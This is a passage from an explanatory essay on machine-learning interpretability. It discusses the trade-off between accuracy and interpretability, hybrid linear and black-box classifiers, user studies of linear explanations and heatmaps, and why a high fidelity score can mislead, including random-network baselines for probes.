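Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without defining interpretability. They suppose that a learning algorithm chooses from a set of classifiers H, and that someone has judged each one interpretable or not. Requiring interpretability restricts the algorithm to the interpretable classifiers, a smaller set H_I. With or without this restriction, the algorithm picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

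The error rate of the chosen classifier on new inputs has two parts:

error = (lowest error rate in the set) + (excess over that lowest rate)

The approximation error is the lowest error rate that any classifier in the set can achieve. Restricting the set to interpretable classifiers can't reduce it, since the original set already included them. The estimation error is the amount by which the chosen classifier's error rate exceeds that minimum. It arises because a classifier can do well on the training examples by luck. A smaller set offers fewer chances for this, so the restriction may reduce the estimation error.

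How large the excess can be depends on the set's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear head with k features and a constant, d is k + 1. With m training examples, the excess is, with high probability, at most of the order of √(d/m). In this invented example, the best interpretable classifier has an error rate of 12 per cent and the best classifier overall has 8 per cent:

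| Training examples | Interpretable set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 + 2 = 14% | 8 + 9 = 17% |
| 50,000 | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2% | 8 + 0.9 = 8.9% |

The restriction improves accuracy when there are few examples. As the number of examples grows, the excess nearly disappears from both columns, and the restriction lowers accuracy by almost the full 4 points. If the interpretable set had contained a classifier as good as the best one overall, the restriction would not have lowered accuracy at any sample size.

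The results reported earlier loosely fit this pattern. A sparse head on insulting comments was more accurate than the dense one, and one version of CALM gained a point on the small CUB collection but lost four on the much larger ImageNet. Other differences between the tasks could also explain these results.

But even with few examples, restricting the choice to an interpretable set may not help. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when the full set contains a classifier with almost no error, the full set's excess can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, a full set with d = 100 has an excess of about 0.01, while an interpretable set with d = 25 and no near-perfect classifier can have an excess of about 0.05.

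These formulas give upper limits on the excess, which can be much smaller for a particular trained classifier. The analysis also requires deciding which classifiers are interpretable without using the training examples, so it does not apply directly to methods that discover their features inside a network trained on the same photographs.

Interpretability can also make learning slower. Suppose the correct rule for recognising a species has three alternatives, such as

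(red crown and short beak) or (pink breast and forked tail) or (black chin)

This rule is short enough to read, but no known algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form in a reasonable time when there are many features, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory none exists. We can rewrite the rule as a list of four conditions that must all hold, each joining one item from every bracket with "or", such as "red crown or pink breast or black chin". With 20 yes-or-no features there are at most 64,000 possible conditions, and an algorithm can quickly find a list that fits. But the list may be far too long to read, and learning it can take more examples. A readable classifier may therefore exist even when the only practical way to learn the task produces an unreadable one.

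### Replacing the black box instead of explaining it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people in areas such as medicine and criminal justice should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of fitting explanations to opaque ones. She expects explanations of black boxes to perpetuate bad practice and thinks they could be catastrophic for society.

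Fidelity gives a simple argument for this position. If an explanation matches the classifier on every input, it could replace the classifier. If it matches on 90 per cent of inputs, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong about theirs. Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, add that different methods can explain the same prediction differently, and that LIME can give very different explanations for two similar inputs.

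The argument for an interpretable replacement is strongest when it is as accurate as the black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always aiming for such a model when a single error could do too much harm, and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. Dziugaite and colleagues cite Rudin's paper for examples of interpretable models that match the best available ones, and for cases where choosing an interpretable model improved performance. In their terms, restricting the choice to interpretable models barely raises the approximation error on these tasks.

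Critics can reply that some tasks lack adequate named features. A bank already records late payments, but a photograph consists of pixels, so a person or another program must detect the red crown before a linear model can use it. If that detection is unreliable, the linear model will be too.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that the concepts used to explain a classifier can be harder to detect than the classes themselves. They trained linear concept detectors on the features of a standard image network and compared them with classifiers of scenes and bird species. They scored both by normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images with the target above images without it, adjusted so that rare and common targets are comparable. For scenes, the median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and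 37.5 per cent for the scenes themselves. For birds, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

Some explanations consisted entirely of concepts that were harder to detect than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while the five concepts with the largest weights in its explanation scored from 39.9 per cent for "toilet" down to 9.6 per cent for "screen door". Because screen doors are so much harder to detect than bathrooms, a network that recognises bathrooms well probably doesn't rely on recognising screen doors first.

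The comparison favours the classes, because the scene classifier had its own large training set, whereas the concept detectors used features from a network trained on other images. More concept labels would probably narrow the gap, but collecting them is a large part of the work of building an interpretable model for images, so the finding still supports the reply. It doesn't affect Rudin's argument where readable features already exist.

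Rafique and colleagues think that interpretable models often can't avoid losing accuracy on large and complex data, and propose a compromise. They combine one linear model per class with a black box. For an input x, the linear models choose class k only if it leads every other class j by a margin θₖ:

wₖ·x − wⱼ·x ≥ θₖ

If no class leads by the required margin, the black box classifies the input. In the first section's example, redpoll was 3 points ahead of sparrow. With only those two classes, the linear models would label the bird if the margin were 2, but a margin of 4 would pass it to the black box. Training penalises large margins so that the linear models classify more cases.

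This design gives some people a complete explanation and others none, whereas a remainder leaves part of every score unexplained. The unexplained cases are the ones that are difficult for the linear models, and they may be the decisions people most want to question.

### What people can do with a linear explanation

In the variance example, the reader gains simplicity by giving up fidelity. Whether that gain helps anyone is a question for experiments with people.

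Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so the two-feature model lost almost no fidelity to the eight-feature one, and any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

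In the first experiment, 1,250 participants saw ten practice apartments and then twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

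Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although copying the model would have made their errors smaller on average. They reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but a second experiment found no significant difference.

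The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, otherwise gave the same results.

Information overload is a likely cause. In the third experiment, people made an estimate before they saw the model, and those shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. A complete and perfectly faithful explanation can therefore distract people from the input.

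The number of features may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to tell which of two models is more accurate (estimated effect 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06). This doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, because predicting a model's output and judging its quality are different skills.

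For images, the reader also has to recognise the features. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 100 people photographs of places with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and asked them to tick the ones present. The software added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four classes. Another 25 people saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
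|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the same answer as the model. Anyone who ticked exactly the right boxes would have scored 100 per cent, so the drop to about 64 per cent came entirely from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The groups were small, mostly 25 people, and results varied widely, so the study can't show whether concepts do better than example images.

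Participants then chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, seeing how many of the model's predictions each one reproduced. Of these participants, 33 per cent chose 16 concepts, 28 per cent chose 8, 21 per cent chose 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. They acknowledge that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than these participants, who knew little about machine learning.

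Neither experiment tests what people remember once the explanation is gone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and ran it with 1,150 participants. People studied images with a classifier's answers and heatmaps explaining those answers, then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. A heatmap method's utility is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without heatmaps, so a utility of 1 means the heatmaps gave no benefit.

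| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people discover this. By the third round of training, people with heatmaps predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without them. None of the six methods tested helped on the ImageNet photographs.

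Colin and colleagues found that standard measures of a heatmap's faithfulness didn't predict when it would be useful. Better predictors were the heatmap's complexity and how hard it was to tell what the highlighted regions had in common across images. A heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not which property of that region mattered. Named features could supply that information, but these experiments didn't include them.

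### Why a high fidelity score can mislead

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice with the same method, using a different collection of labelled photographs each time. The explanation for "corn field" used field, plant, sky and streetlight with the first collection, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with the second. Dogs appeared in 0.5 per cent of the photographs in the first collection and 12 per cent in the second. Each explanation may fit its own collection and still fail on the photographs the classifier is used on in practice.

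Eshbaugh's network for predicting California house prices shows the same dependence. Its linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 on districts in the middle of the income range, but only 0.29 on the poorest tenth. A user who knew only the first figure would trust the surrogate too much in poor districts.

High fidelity also doesn't make a surrogate a good model of the world. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the surrogate imitated the network closely but predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to them. Geometry explains why it couldn't do better. Let y be the true costs and f the network's predictions, and write Py and Pf for their best linear fits. If we fit and test on the same data,

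E[(y − Pf)²] = E[(y − Py)²] + E[(Py − Pf)²]

The last term can't be negative, so a linear surrogate can't predict the truth better than the best linear model with the same features, no matter how faithful the surrogate is to the classifier.

The size of Eshbaugh's gap is harder to accept. The two linear models had R² values of 0.67 and 0.78, so the last term would be 0.11 of the variance in costs. That term is also the part of the network's errors that a linear model could predict. The network's R² was 0.87, so its errors are only 0.13 of the variance. Adding a linear correction would raise its R² to 0.98, which seems too high for medical costs. Differences between training and test data may account for some of the gap, and Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for this dataset.

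A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If a classifier labels 95 per cent of photographs "not a redpoll", an explanation that always predicts that label will match the classifier 95 per cent of the time without using any features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that chance is often too weak a comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis tested many regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends checking whether a method for explaining networks also produces findings on a network that has learned nothing.

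To do this, researchers give the network random weights, apply the same method, and repeat the process B times. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks reaches the real network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this to linear probes, which are linear models that predict a label from a network's hidden features. Probes predicted whether a film review was positive from each layer of BERT, and every layer did much better than guessing. But probes on randomly reset copies of BERT also did well, and none of the real layers did significantly better than the copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

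The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words that enter the network and survives random processing. The probe is accurate, but its accuracy isn't evidence that training taught the network to represent sentiment. Similarly, a linear surrogate can reproduce the outputs of a random network with high fidelity, but giving its features names like "red crown" would not show that the network had learned to recognise crowns.

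Besides using random weights as a control, researchers can randomise the feature names to test whether the names matter. The bird classifiers, for example, worked as well with random words as with descriptions of birds. They had perfect fidelity to their linear heads, and researchers could tell that the descriptions added nothing only by comparing them with random words.
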